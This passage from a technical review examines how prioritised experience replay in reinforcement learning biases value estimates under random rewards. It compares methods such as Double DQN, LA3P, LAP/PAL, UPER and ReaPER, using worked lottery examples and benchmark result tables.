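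Double Q-learning deals with maximisation bias by keeping two estimates of every value, using one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. In the example with ten actions, suppose the two sets of errors are independent. The chosen action's second estimate is then as likely to be 10 too low as 10 too high, so the targets average 0 and the original bias disappears. The targets are also symmetric around 0, so prioritising adds no bias either.

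Double DQN does not correct the lottery's distorted value, because the prize is real and not an error in an estimate. If both estimates learn from the same distorted mix of prizes and blanks, both settle at 3.30. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's agents used Double DQN targets and still preferred the risky branch.

Double DQN also only partly implements the idea, because its target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trains two value functions, each supplying targets for the other, and reports less overestimation than Double DQN on 57 Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Double DQN sometimes underestimates values, but considers mild underestimation often preferable to systematic overestimation.

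The Atari runs of van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the two problems are partly separate. As they strengthened prioritisation, the share of runs with impossible values rose from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Double Q-learning was far more stable at every level of prioritisation, but its share rose by almost as many percentage points as that of ordinary Q-learning. Leaving out importance weights raised the share by up to a further 10%.

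Part of double Q-learning's advantage in that comparison came from evaluating actions with a target network. To isolate the effect of choosing and evaluating actions with different networks, van Hasselt and colleagues tested a variant that chooses the action with the target network but evaluates it with the current one. It produced impossible values in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for ordinary Q-learning, so using separate networks helps by itself.

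### Agents with a separate policy network

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an agent can't compare the values of all of them. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to choose the action. The value network, called the critic, supplies the gradient used to update the actor. In the simplest arrangement, both networks train on the same batch, so prioritised replay also determines which states the actor learns from.

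Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that this is a mistake, because the critic is least reliable where its TD error is large. Their proof starts by splitting the TD error of a transition in two:

δ = [true value − estimate for the current pair] + γ · [estimate − true value for the next pair].

If the TD error δ is not zero, the critic must be wrong about the value of the current state-action pair, the next pair or both. For some transitions, a larger TD error means a larger error in one of these values. The actor's gradient depends on the critic's values, so the paper concludes that a larger TD error on these transitions can move the gradient further from the one that correct values would give.

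The argument supports a tendency at most, as the paper's use of "some" and "can" suggests. The split assumes that true values produce no TD error on any transition, which holds in a deterministic environment but not when outcomes are random, as in a lottery. Errors in the two value estimates can also cancel. With γ = 0.9, a critic that overrates the current pair by 4.5 and the next by 5 has a TD error of zero, so a small TD error doesn't prove that the critic is reliable.

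With a deterministic policy, the actor follows the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the action. If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the error changes neither this gradient nor the ranking of actions. An error that varies with the action does distort the gradient, and the size of the TD error doesn't measure that variation.

Saglam and colleagues' remedy, LA3P, gives the actor and critic partly different data. For half of each batch, both train on the same uniformly drawn transitions. For the other half, the critic trains on transitions with large TD errors, and the actor on transitions drawn with probability inversely proportional to their priority. The networks share half their data because they depend on each other. The critic's targets use the actor's choices, which may be poor in states where the actor never trains. LA3P also adopts the corrected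 loss and priorities that Fujimoto and colleagues designed to avoid favouring outliers.

Saglam and colleagues combined LA3P with two standard actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and trained each combination on eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps per task. LA3P had the highest average return on all eight tasks with TD3 and on six with SAC. The TD3 results on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, were as follows.

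| Replay method with TD3 | Average return on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prioritised replay | 7,035 |
| Uniform replay | 7,825 |
| Prioritised replay with the corrected loss and priorities | 10,053 |
| LA3P | 11,225 |

It is less clear why LA3P works. Ordinary prioritised replay was not consistently worse than uniform replay. With TD3, its average was lower on five tasks and higher on three, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Saglam and colleagues also removed parts of LA3P one at a time on four tasks. Removing the corrected loss from the prioritised half reduced the return most on every task, to 4,580 on HalfCheetah. Removing the shared transitions, which they call the most crucial component, reduced it by 1% to 15%.

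No experiment removed the low-error sampling for the actor, because it was considered the backbone of the method. The closest comparison to such a test is between the last two rows of the table, but those methods also differ in the shared uniform half. The experiments therefore give good evidence for the full method and for correcting the critic's loss, but only indirect evidence that transitions with large TD errors mislead the actor.

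## Experiments comparing prioritised with uniform replay

Most experiments on prioritised replay report only the agent's score. Fewer compare the agent's value estimates with the true values, and fewer still record which of two options it prefers. The score alone doesn't show whether the value estimates are biased, because bias can leave it unchanged and unrelated factors can change it.

### Value error on the Blind Cliffwalk

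On the Blind Cliffwalk, Schaul and colleagues counted the updates an agent needed before the mean squared difference between its value estimates and the true values fell below 0.001, for chains of 2 to 16 states. They compared uniform replay with an oracle that always replays whichever transition most reduces the total error. The oracle's advantage grew exponentially with the length of the chain, but no real agent could identify that transition. The proportional and rank-based variants of prioritised replay were also much faster than uniform replay when a linear model estimated the values.

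Prioritising sped up learning without causing lasting bias. Every action in the Cliffwalk has one fixed outcome, and the linear model could represent every value exactly because it had a separate weight for each state-action pair as well as a shared constant. The experiment therefore shows how much faster prioritising can spread a rare reward through the value estimates when it cannot change the values they converge to.

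### Scores on Atari games

In the Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues measured the score in each game, rescaled it so that random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%, and took the median over games.

| Agent | Games | Median with uniform replay | Median with prioritised replay | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, rank-based | 49 | 48% | 106% | 41 |
| Double DQN, rank-based | 57 | 111% | 113% | 38 |
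| Double DQN, proportional | 57 | 111% | 128% | 42 |

Prioritised replay produced a large gain over DQN. Over Double DQN, the rank-based variant barely changed the median score but learned much faster, matching the baseline's best scores after 47% of the training time. The proportional variant did so after 38%. The two variants sometimes differed widely on the same game. In Space Invaders, the baseline scored 191%, the rank-based agent 291% and the proportional agent 693%. In Surround, the baseline scored 77%, the rank-based agent 103% and the proportional agent 58%.

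These scores come from one training run per game and use the best agent found during that run, so results for single games are unreliable. Scores improved on about 40 games in each comparison, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the prioritised agents also had a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and the table doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of the learning rate.

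The experiments were also poorly suited to revealing bias from random outcomes. Clipping kept rewards and TD errors between −1 and 1, so no reward could be a rare outlier like the lottery's prize of 100. The games also had little randomness, so an agent could score well on them with a method that would mislead it badly where outcomes were more random. Schaul and colleagues briefly tried prioritising by how much a transition's error had changed since its last replay, which would stop an agent from returning to errors that never shrink. This did no better than prioritising by TD error, and they suggested this might be because the environments they had tested were "near-deterministic".

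### The effect of full correction

If the gains on Atari depended on giving surprising transitions extra influence, full importance weighting should remove them. Schaul and colleagues tested this on a few selected games by comparing the scores of rank-based agents trained with β = 1 throughout, rank-based agents trained with β = 0, and agents trained with uniform replay.

Full correction slowed early learning compared with no correction, but it lowered the risk that an agent would settle too soon on a mediocre policy, and it sometimes gave better final scores. This comparison is confounded because the uncorrected agents' learning rate was a quarter of the fully corrected agents' rate. The fully corrected agents also did better on average than agents using uniform replay, a cleaner comparison because both groups had the same learning rate.

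That result suggests that some of the benefit remains when the weights cancel prioritisation's effect on the average update. The evidence is limited because the experiment used selected games, and dividing by the largest weight in a batch would have left some of the prioritisation uncorrected. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that prioritised replay works only by distorting the values.

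The best-known later evidence for prioritised replay also comes from scores. Hessel and colleagues removed Rainbow's components one at a time, and the median Atari score fell most when they removed prioritised replay or multi-step targets, which add up several observed rewards before using a value estimate. Rainbow prioritises by its distributional training loss, so this result supports prioritising in general more than it supports using the TD error as the priority. Panahi and colleagues list Rainbow among follow-up studies whose results were mixed overall.

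### A chain with known values

Panahi and colleagues examined where the benefit of prioritised replay comes from, using an environment small enough that the true values can be calculated. The environment is a chain of 50 states. Each episode starts at the left end, each action moves the agent one state left or right, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the right end. The discount factor is 0.99.

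In the first experiments, the agent estimated the value of each state under a policy that moves left or right at random, using a buffer filled by that policy. The measure was value error, the squared difference between estimated and true values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The paper compares uniform replay with three ways of prioritising.

- A simple version draws transitions in proportion to the size of their TD error, with no importance weights. In the notation used so far, α = 1 and β = 0.
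- The standard version of Schaul and colleagues has α = 0.6, raises β from 0.4 to 1, and mixes in a small share of uniform draws.
- An expected-error version draws transitions according to a learned estimate of the average TD error in their starting state.

With a look-up table, all three reduced the error faster than uniform replay. The recorded sampling probabilities show why the simple version was faster. It first drew mostly the rewarded transition, then the transitions just before it, and so on back along the chain. Uniform replay mostly drew transitions near the start, where the random policy spends most of its time and where there was nothing to learn yet.

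With a table, the simple version should reach the true values, even though the random moves make the targets for each state vary. Left and right are equally likely, so every state is an even gamble between two targets, and the fixed-point formula does not distort even gambles. Like the Cliffwalk, this experiment measures speed under conditions where the bias does not appear.

With a neural network of two 32-unit layers, prioritised replay had a smaller advantage over uniform replay. The simple version's error rose early in training before falling to the level of the other two. Panahi and colleagues tentatively attributed this rise to inflated values spreading backwards from the reward. Learning did not need a target network for stability, because the buffer came from the same policy that the agent was evaluating, but copying weights to the target network less often still reduced the early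 rise in error. With one copy every 500 updates, the values along the chain followed much the same pattern as those learned with a table.

The sampling also differed, because a randomly initialised network makes errors in every state from the start. The simple version therefore spread its draws more evenly and followed the reward back along the chain less closely. The advantage seen in a table depends on errors being small everywhere except where new information has just arrived, which isn't true of a newly initialised network.

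### Skewed noise and expected errors

In one experiment, Panahi and colleagues did create the conditions for bias, by adding asymmetric noise to the reward at the end of the chain. The noise averaged zero, so the true values stayed the same. They again measured value error with a neural network, averaged over 30 runs.

The noise degraded the simple version's performance even after tuning. The standard version was robust to it, which the paper attributes to that version's importance weights and uniform draws. The expected-error version fell between the two.

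We would expect this from the fixed-point formula, but it isn't a clean test of the formula. The simple version already had trouble with networks without noise, and large random errors can disrupt a network in other ways. Repeating the experiment with symmetric noise of the same variance would separate these explanations, because symmetric noise should not move the fixed point.

The expected-error version trains a second model, h, to predict the TD error from the state. When h is stored as a table, each new error δ moves h(s) by a small fraction of δ − h(s), so h(s) approaches the average error. When the agent chooses its own actions, h also depends on the action. Once the lottery's value is correct, its errors average to zero, so an accurate h would give the agent no reason to revisit it.

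Even an inaccurate h has an advantage over the ordinary TD error because its prediction doesn't depend on which outcome occurred. Prizes and blanks recorded for the same action therefore get the same priority, except where one priority is more out of date than another, and the mix of sampled outcomes stays close to the mix in the buffer. The method still trains on some states more than others, so it doesn't remove the bias that arises when a network cannot fit every state.

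Learning h adds little work if the agent already needs it. Gradient TD methods, which stabilise learning from another policy's data, estimate h for their updates, and Panahi and colleagues used one such method, EQRC, in some experiments. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also criticises TD errors for mixing learnable error with irreducible randomness, but replaces them with explicit measures of uncertainty.

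### Better values, but no better control

Panahi and colleagues then had the agents find the reward themselves in the same 50-state chain. The agents chose their own actions, with 10% random moves, for 100,000 steps. The score was now the number of steps taken to reach the goal, measured over 50 runs.

With a look-up table, uniform replay did better than the simple and expected-error versions of prioritised replay, and the standard version matched it. The simple version eventually came close to the best policy, but the expected-error version performed poorly. With neural networks, the results varied so much between runs that the paper draws no conclusion about which method was better.

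Two refinements helped in the tabular setting. Sampling each batch without replacement prevents the agent from filling it with copies of one surprising transition, as can happen when it first reaches the goal. This change clearly improved the simple version in control, making its advantage over uniform replay nearly significant. Recomputing every priority in the buffer every ten steps helped about as much, and combining the two added little. Neither gave a clear benefit with neural networks. Pan and colleagues had found clearer benefits from keeping priorities current, so the effect of out-of-date priorities seems to depend on the task and the training set-up.

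The last experiment in the paper covers four small control tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Cliffworld (a grid with a large penalty for walking off a cliff). Panahi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate using 30 runs, then measured its score on 100 new ones so that a learning rate that got lucky in the first runs would not inflate the reported score. No version of prioritised replay learned faster than uniform replay on any task.

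In individual runs on Cliffworld, agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed to poor scores late in training. Agents with ordinary prioritised replay did so somewhat less often, and those with expected-error priorities much less often. This difference was mostly not visible in the averages. A steadier priority may help particularly when penalties are large and infrequent, but the experiment measured only scores, so it doesn't show what happened to the values.

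The paper concludes that noise in the TD error does not explain why uniform replay does so well, because removing the noise from the priorities did not make them better than uniform sampling. This holds for the tasks tested, but actions in the control chain and in the standard forms of the four small tasks have deterministic outcomes, so noisy outcomes could hardly have been the problem there. It is still unclear how expected-error priorities affect control when rewards are highly random.

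### Benchmark studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have not established whether prioritised or uniform replay performs better. In the largest, *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues tested replay methods on simulated robots. Prioritised replay scored about the same as uniform replay on 29 humanoid tasks with many simulations running in parallel. When one agent learned 20 humanoid tasks together, prioritised replay gave modest gains but took considerably more computing time.

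Korniak and colleagues got better results with a sampler that ignores TD errors and favours recent transitions. The probability of drawing a transition falls smoothly with its age, and in a full buffer the newest is about a thousand times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. On the parallel humanoid tasks, agents using this sampler learned up to 1.35 times as fast as those using uniform replay. The gain was largest when the agent made few updates for each new step of experience. With many updates per step, an agent trains often on recent data even under uniform replay, and the sampler made little difference.

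The age of a transition doesn't depend on whether its outcome was lucky, so this sampler doesn't tend to replay prizes more than blanks of the same age. It can therefore differ strongly from uniform sampling without exaggerating rare outcomes. The study measured only returns and success rates, so it cannot show whether its prioritised agents had distorted values.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* reports much larger gains in score from ordinary prioritised replay, which sets priorities by TD error. On DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key and open a door to reach a goal, the success rate after a million steps was 20% with uniform replay and 76% with prioritised replay. On a robot manipulation task called Scene, the rates were 44% and 62%. Both comparisons had five runs per method. Priorities from a vision-language model, which evaluates recordings of the agent's behaviour, raised success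 further, to 100% on DoorKey and 88% on Scene.

*DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a small study on Cartpole. The prioritised agents learned in fewer episodes but sometimes finished with lower scores than the uniform ones, by about 100 points in one configuration. They took about two minutes to train instead of 20 seconds. According to the paper, uniform replay was already sufficient because Cartpole is predictable and has few states.

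Prioritising tended to help most when useful transitions were rare and hard to find by uniform sampling, as they are in DoorKey and the Cliffwalk but not in Cartpole. The control version of the 50-state chain is a clear exception, since prioritising didn't help even though the only reward is at the far end.

### Why scores are weak evidence about bias

An agent's score can improve even if its learned values are biased. The agent may learn useful values sooner but settle on slightly wrong ones, and it will still score higher as long as the errors don't reverse important choices. Van Hasselt and colleagues found Atari agents that played reasonably well with impossible value estimates. In the lottery experiment of Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, agents with α = 0.1 and no weights earned almost the maximum, although their estimate of the lottery's value, as calculated from the formula, was about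 50% too high.

A lower score also does not show that the agent is pursuing something else. In the control version of the 50-state chain, each action has a single outcome and a table can store every value, so uniform and prioritised replay share the same correct fixed point. The simple version of prioritised replay still took longer to reach the goal. Its lower score must therefore come from how it learned, for instance from wasted updates or poor exploration.

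The chain experiments also show that, within a single environment, prioritising can reduce value error without improving the score. It gave more accurate values sooner when the data came from a fixed policy, but no advantage when the agent had to collect its own data. Accurate values for a random policy are less useful to an agent that must find a better policy.

A stronger test changes only the feature that is supposed to cause the bias and keeps the expected reward the same. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof did this in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, they replaced each positive reward r with r − 30 2% of the time and with about r + 0.61 otherwise. The average is still r, so the best policy for expected reward is unchanged. They then tested the agents on the unmodified games. The table shows the average score over training, from five runs per game with squared error,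 α = 0.6 and β rising from 0.4 towards 1.

| Game | Uniform, ordinary rewards | Prioritised, ordinary rewards | Uniform, rare penalties | Prioritised, rare penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23.7 | 23.0 | 22.1 | 6.7 |
| Breakout | 17.2 | 19.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Freeway | 53.0 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 1.8 |
| Seaquest | 32.6 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| Space Invaders | 83.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 19.6 |

With ordinary rewards, the two methods had fairly similar scores in most games. The rare penalties reduced uniform replay's score by 7% to 20%. They reduced prioritised replay's score by at least 71% in every game except Breakout, where both methods' scores fell by about a fifth.

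The fixed-point formula suggests a reason. A reward of 1 becomes −29 on 2% of occasions and 1.61 otherwise, so its true average is still 1. With squared error and the common setting of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the agent would learn a value of about −0.04 and treat scoring a point as worthless.

The formula doesn't explain the whole result. Once β reaches 0.7, the formula gives the same reward a learned value of 0.52, which should be enough to make scoring attractive again. Yet the average of 1.8 in Freeway is too low for the agent to have recovered strongly during training. An agent that has stopped scoring collects little evidence that this was a mistake, which could prolong the failure. The large random errors may also have destabilised the network. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof chose each method's learning rate on the ordinary games and kept it for the altered ones, so tuning the rates on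 the altered games might narrow the gap.

They also tested the corrected sampler from their lottery experiment, this time drawing uniformly within groups of similar transitions. This restored most of the lost performance, reaching 38.6 in Freeway and 75.6 in Space Invaders. The result suggests that the mix of outcomes caused the loss, but the evidence is weaker than in their lottery experiment. Exact repeats of a state are rare in these games, so a separate network sorted the screens into groups, with at most 256 groups in four of the five games. Each group contains many different screens, so drawing uniformly within it also undoes some of the prioritisation between states and makes the method more like uniform replay.

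### Measuring a choice between a sure and a risky reward

The lottery experiment by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof directly measured preference under prioritised replay, because only the choice between the two actions could affect the score. With β rising from 0.4 to 1, agents using prioritised replay took the sure reward in about 61% of tests, averaged over training, compared with 98% under uniform replay.

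Testing a single sure amount shows that the preference reversed but not how far it moved. Varying the amount would show where the agent becomes indifferent between it and the lottery, which measures the lottery's value from behaviour alone. For agents with fixed exponents, that amount should match the lottery's calculated fixed point, for example 3.30 at the common setting with squared error.

Recording the value estimates for both actions in the same runs would show whether the agents' choices follow from those estimates. An even chance of winning or losing 100 would be a useful control, because with squared error both uniform and prioritised replay should value it at 0. If prioritised agents also came to prefer or avoid that gamble, the cause would have to be something other than the exaggeration of rare outcomes. The experiment should force the agents to try both actions often enough to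 keep prizes from disappearing from the buffer.

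## Priority rules and losses designed to avoid the bias

Importance weights can cancel the bias from prioritised sampling, but large weights can destabilise a network, and dividing them by the largest in a batch leaves some of the bias in place. Some researchers have therefore chosen a loss that suits the sampling, while others have based the priority on something other than the raw TD error.

### Choosing a loss to suit the sampling

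An agent can prioritise transitions by TD error and still learn the mean of the targets if its loss compensates for the sampling. Fujimoto and colleagues' equivalence theorem implies that prioritised replay with priority exponent α, a loss of |δ|^τ and no importance weights has the same fixed point as uniform replay with a loss of |δ|^(τ+α). That fixed point is the mean when τ + α = 2, so the loss should be |δ|^1.4 for α = 0.6 and the absolute error for α = 1.

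When the estimate for the lottery with a 1% chance of 100 is at its correct value of 1, half of all draws at α = 1 are prizes. Under squared error, each prize moves the estimate 99 times as far as a blank, so the estimate rises. Under absolute error, every draw moves it by the same amount, so the prizes and blanks cancel and the estimate stays at 1.

This combination also makes the updates less noisy. With uniform replay and squared error, the gradient has size 99 on one draw in a hundred and size 1 on the rest, which gives a variance of 99. With prioritised replay and an absolute error scaled to give the same average gradient, every gradient has size 1.98 and the variance is 3.9. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that no other combination of loss and priority with the same average gradient has a lower variance. An agent can therefore benefit from prioritising without changing the values it learns,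 provided its priorities are up to date.

Absolute error has a drawback, which is that the steps don't shrink as the estimate approaches its target, so the agent can overshoot. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore use the Huber loss in their corrected algorithm, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized experience replay (LAP). Its sampling probabilities are

P(i) = max(|δ_i|^α, 1) / Σ_k max(|δ_k|^α, 1),

and it has no importance weights. Transitions with errors below 1 all have the same priority, and the Huber loss treats their errors as squared errors. Above 1, the priority rises with the error while the size of each update stays constant. The minimum priority of 1 also prevents transitions with tiny errors from almost never being replayed.

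For example, suppose a buffer holds four transitions with errors of 16, 4, 0.5 and 0.01, and α = 0.5. Their priorities are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the agent draws them 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time. Their Huber gradients have sizes 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.01. Multiplying each probability by its gradient size gives average contributions to the update in the ratio 4 : 2 : 0.5 : 0.01.

Uniform replay can produce the same expected gradient as LAP if the loss is changed to what Fujimoto and colleagues call the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL). For a TD error δ, PAL is δ²/2 when |δ| ≤ 1 and |δ|^(1+α)/(1+α) otherwise, in both cases divided by the average LAP priority in the buffer. An agent that uses PAL needs no sum-tree or stored priorities, so out-of-date priorities cannot affect it.

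### What LAP and PAL learn

This loss never raises the error to a power above 2, so LAP and PAL remove the extra pull towards outliers that ordinary prioritised replay adds to squared error. But for errors above 1 the power is 1 + α, which is below 2 unless α = 1. With skewed outcomes, the estimate can therefore settle between the median and the mean.

The next table shows the calculated value of a lottery with a 1% chance of winning. All three methods use the Huber loss with a threshold of 1.

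| Prize | True value | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | LAP or PAL, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

LAP correctly estimates the value of the lottery with the smallest prize, because every error lies in the range where it samples uniformly and uses squared error. It underestimates the lotteries with larger prizes, so an agent choosing between the last lottery and a sure 0.5 would wrongly take the sure reward.

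Lin's risky action has a true value of −8. LAP with α = 0.6 estimates it at about −9.06, whereas prioritised replay with squared error estimates it at −7.35 at the common setting. LAP therefore errs in the opposite direction, giving too much weight to the usual outcome instead of the rare one.

At α = 1 the loss is the squared error throughout, and both methods learn the mean exactly. The choice of α is therefore a compromise between accuracy and robustness to extreme targets, which may reflect real events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of drone communication networks, where an agent may need to learn from rare events such as sudden congestion or a drone running out of energy.

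### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both methods on robots simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. They added each method to TD3, which normally uses squared error and uniform replay. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Task | TD3 | With prioritised replay | With LAP | With PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
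| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

The differences are clearest on Humanoid, the hardest task, where a human-shaped robot learns to walk. Ordinary prioritised replay lowered the return by about 800, while the corrected methods, LAP and PAL, raised it by about 1,400 and 1,800. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the paper reports no meaningful difference between them on any task.

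PAL samples uniformly, so its gain on Humanoid must come from the loss. LAP has the same average gradient as PAL and did no better, which suggests that LAP's uneven sampling contributed little on these tasks. In tests that removed parts of PAL, the change in the average gradient also contributed most to its performance.

On ten Atari games, sampling mattered more. LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of them, with a mean gain in final score of 53% and a median gain of 25%. PAL scored below ordinary prioritised replay in six games, but it still improved on Double DQN with uniform replay by 20% on average, compared with 38% for ordinary prioritised replay. Part of the benefit usually credited to prioritisation may therefore come from the changed loss.

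The Atari evidence for this is indirect because PAL reproduces the average gradient of LAP, not that of ordinary prioritised replay. To match ordinary prioritised replay at the common setting, a loss would have to raise small errors to the power 2.36 and large ones to the power 1.36, whereas PAL with α = 0.6 uses powers of 2 and 1.6. A few games may also account for much of the mean gains, since LAP's mean gain over Double DQN was 148% but its median gain was 24%.

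These experiments measured only returns, so they don't show whether the values became less biased.

### Separating uncertainty from chance

LAP keeps the TD error as the priority and changes how the agent learns from it. Another approach replaces the TD error. Schaul and colleagues wrote that the ideal priority would be the amount an agent can expect to learn from a transition, and offered the TD error as a measurable substitute.

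*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* starts from a decomposition of the average squared TD error of a state-action pair:

E[δ²] = variance of the targets + (mean of the targets − Q)².

The variance is irreducible because training cannot remove it, while the other term is reducible and falls to zero when the estimate reaches the mean. When the estimate for the lottery is exactly 1, the irreducible part is 99 and the reducible part is 0.

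The agent cannot observe either part directly, so the proposed algorithm, UPER, estimates them with an ensemble of predictors. Each predictor estimates the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles. The spread of the ensemble's average distribution gives the irreducible part, A. The reducible part, E, is the disagreement between the predictors plus the squared distance between their average estimate and the target of the stored transition. The priority is then

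p = ½ · log(1 + E/A).

This formula gives the information gained about an unknown mean from one noisy observation when the prior and the noise are both normally distributed. If E is 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 lowers the priority from 0.35 to 0.05, because a noisier sample is less informative. Using E alone as the priority did not work well in practice.

The first test of UPER was a problem with five actions, each with an average reward of 2 and normally distributed noise. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 across the actions. Prioritising by TD error sampled the noisiest action too often and left larger errors in the value estimates. UPER did about as well as an oracle that set priorities by the true distance from the mean.

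The UPER paper also tests agents in a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end. Prioritising by TD error concentrated replay on the noisy states, but the agent still learned faster than with uniform replay. UPER directed more replay towards the end of the route, and the agent learned faster still.

On 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score throughout training than several alternatives, including the same ensemble with TD-error priorities. That comparison isolates the effect of the priority, but it used only three runs per game. The learning rate and priority exponent may have favoured UPER, because the researchers tuned them for UPER on five games, including Asterix and Chopper Command, where it had some of its largest gains. In a smaller test with another method of predicting return distributions, UPER did better on four of five games and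 about the same on the fifth.

### The outcome in UPER's priority

UPER can still distort the mix of outcomes, because the distance in its reducible term depends on the stored transition's target. Once the predictors agree, the priority is ½ · log(1 + δ²/A), which measures each error relative to the action's usual noise. A noisy action therefore doesn't get more replay just because it is noisy, but a rare outcome of that action still has a much higher priority than a common one.

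In the lottery, once the predictors have learned the correct distribution, the prize has a priority of 2.30 and each blank 0.005. At α = 1, the agent draws the prize about 458 times as often as any single blank, compared with 99 times under TD-error priorities. At the common setting, the estimate settles at about 4.4, which is further from the true value of 1 than the 3.30 reached with ordinary prioritised replay. This calculation assumes that the quantiles can represent the learned distribution exactly, but in practice they only approximate it.

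The bandit and gridworld experiments could not reveal this bias because their noise was symmetric. UPER keeps the importance weights of prioritised replay, so the bias disappears if β reaches 1 and the agent has time to adjust.

Leaving out the distance to the target would remove the direct dependence on outcomes, since the predictors' disagreement depends only on the state and action. But the researchers included the distance because an ensemble can agree on a wrong value. If all its members start with identical estimates, disagreement alone would indicate that there is nothing to learn. In a version of the five-action problem where the average rewards differed, including the distance generally gave more accurate values.

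### Giving less priority to unreliable targets

A TD error can also be large because the target contains a poor estimate of the next state's value. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025) address this problem in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* with a method called ReaPER. They argue that an agent should learn the later steps of an episode first, because the targets for earlier steps depend on them.

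ReaPER gives each transition a reliability score:

R_t = 1 − (sum of |δ| after step t) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode).

The last transition always has a reliability of 1. The agent multiplies R^ω by |δ|^α to get the sampling priority, and ω controls how much reliability affects the result. The agent applies importance weights as usual. The table shows an example with both exponents set to 1.

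| Step | Size of TD error | Reliability | Share of draws, ordinary prioritised replay | Share of draws, ReaPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 30% | 28% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 62% |

Pleiss and colleagues compared ReaPER with ordinary prioritised replay, using the same Double DQN agent for both.

| Task | Steps to reach the score threshold, prioritised replay | Steps, ReaPER |
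|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 18,500 | 14,550 |
| CartPole | 20,650 | 15,850 |
| LunarLander | 54,600 | 38,500 |

These are averages over 20 runs. On LunarLander, ReaPER also reached the threshold in 95% of runs, compared with 80% for ordinary prioritised replay. On five Atari games, its peak scores were 30% higher on average. It did better in four and matched ordinary prioritised replay in the fifth.

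Pleiss and colleagues also prove that ReaPER's value error is no greater than that of ordinary prioritised replay, which in turn does no worse than uniform replay. The proof assumes that the error in a target is at most a constant times the sum of later TD errors in the episode. A lottery that ends the episode violates this assumption. No TD errors follow the draw, so the assumption implies that its target is exact, yet the target is either 100 or 0 and the true value is 1. The guarantee therefore does not cover the random outcomes that cause the bias.

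Every try of the one-step lottery has a reliability of 1, so ReaPER samples the tries exactly as ordinary prioritised replay does and gives the same value of 3.30 at the common setting.

In longer episodes, reliability depends on what happened after the transition, which is partly chance. In the lottery that requires two wins in a row, a loss on the first draw ends the episode and has reliability 1. A win leads to a second draw with a large error of its own, so the first win has lower reliability. With α and ω at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the estimate before the first draw settles at about 2.26, compared with 2.75 under ordinary prioritised replay. The true value is 1, so reliability happens to reduce the bias here. If a win on the first draw ended the episode and a loss did not, reliability would favour the win and could increase the bias.

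DisCor (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) also reduces the influence of inaccurate targets. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) describes it as computing an optimal training distribution and reweighting the updates to match. Importance weights that restored uniform replay would undo this correction.

The effect of such a weighting on the mix of outcomes depends on how the agent estimates the error in a target. If it averages that error over all possible next states, every transition from the same state-action pair gets the same weight. If it uses only the recorded next state, the weights can differ between outcomes. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 100 and otherwise ends with no reward. Halving the weight of transitions to that state because its value is uncertain would lower the action's value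 from 10 to about 5.3. In a look-up table, this distortion would fade as the agent learned the state's value and the weights became equal.

### Prioritising loss that can still fall

Sujit and colleagues propose a simpler way to identify transitions the agent can learn from. Their method, ReLo, computes a transition's loss with both the current network and the target network, using the same target value for each. The priority is the current network's loss minus the target network's loss, with negative values set to zero and a small constant added.

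The target network stands in for a model that has not trained on the latest data. A transition that is merely noisy has a large loss under both networks, so the difference between their losses should be small. If the agent has forgotten how to predict a transition, the current network has a larger loss than the target network, and the transition gets a high priority.

In the lottery, this difference depends strongly on the outcome. If the target network's estimate is 1 and the current estimate has fallen to 0.9, the squared error for the prize has risen from 9,801 to about 9,821, while the error for a blank has fallen from 1 to 0.81. Before the agent adds the small constant, the prize has a priority of about 19.8 and each blank has 0. If the current estimate has instead risen to 1.1, each blank has a priority of 0.21 and the prize has 0.

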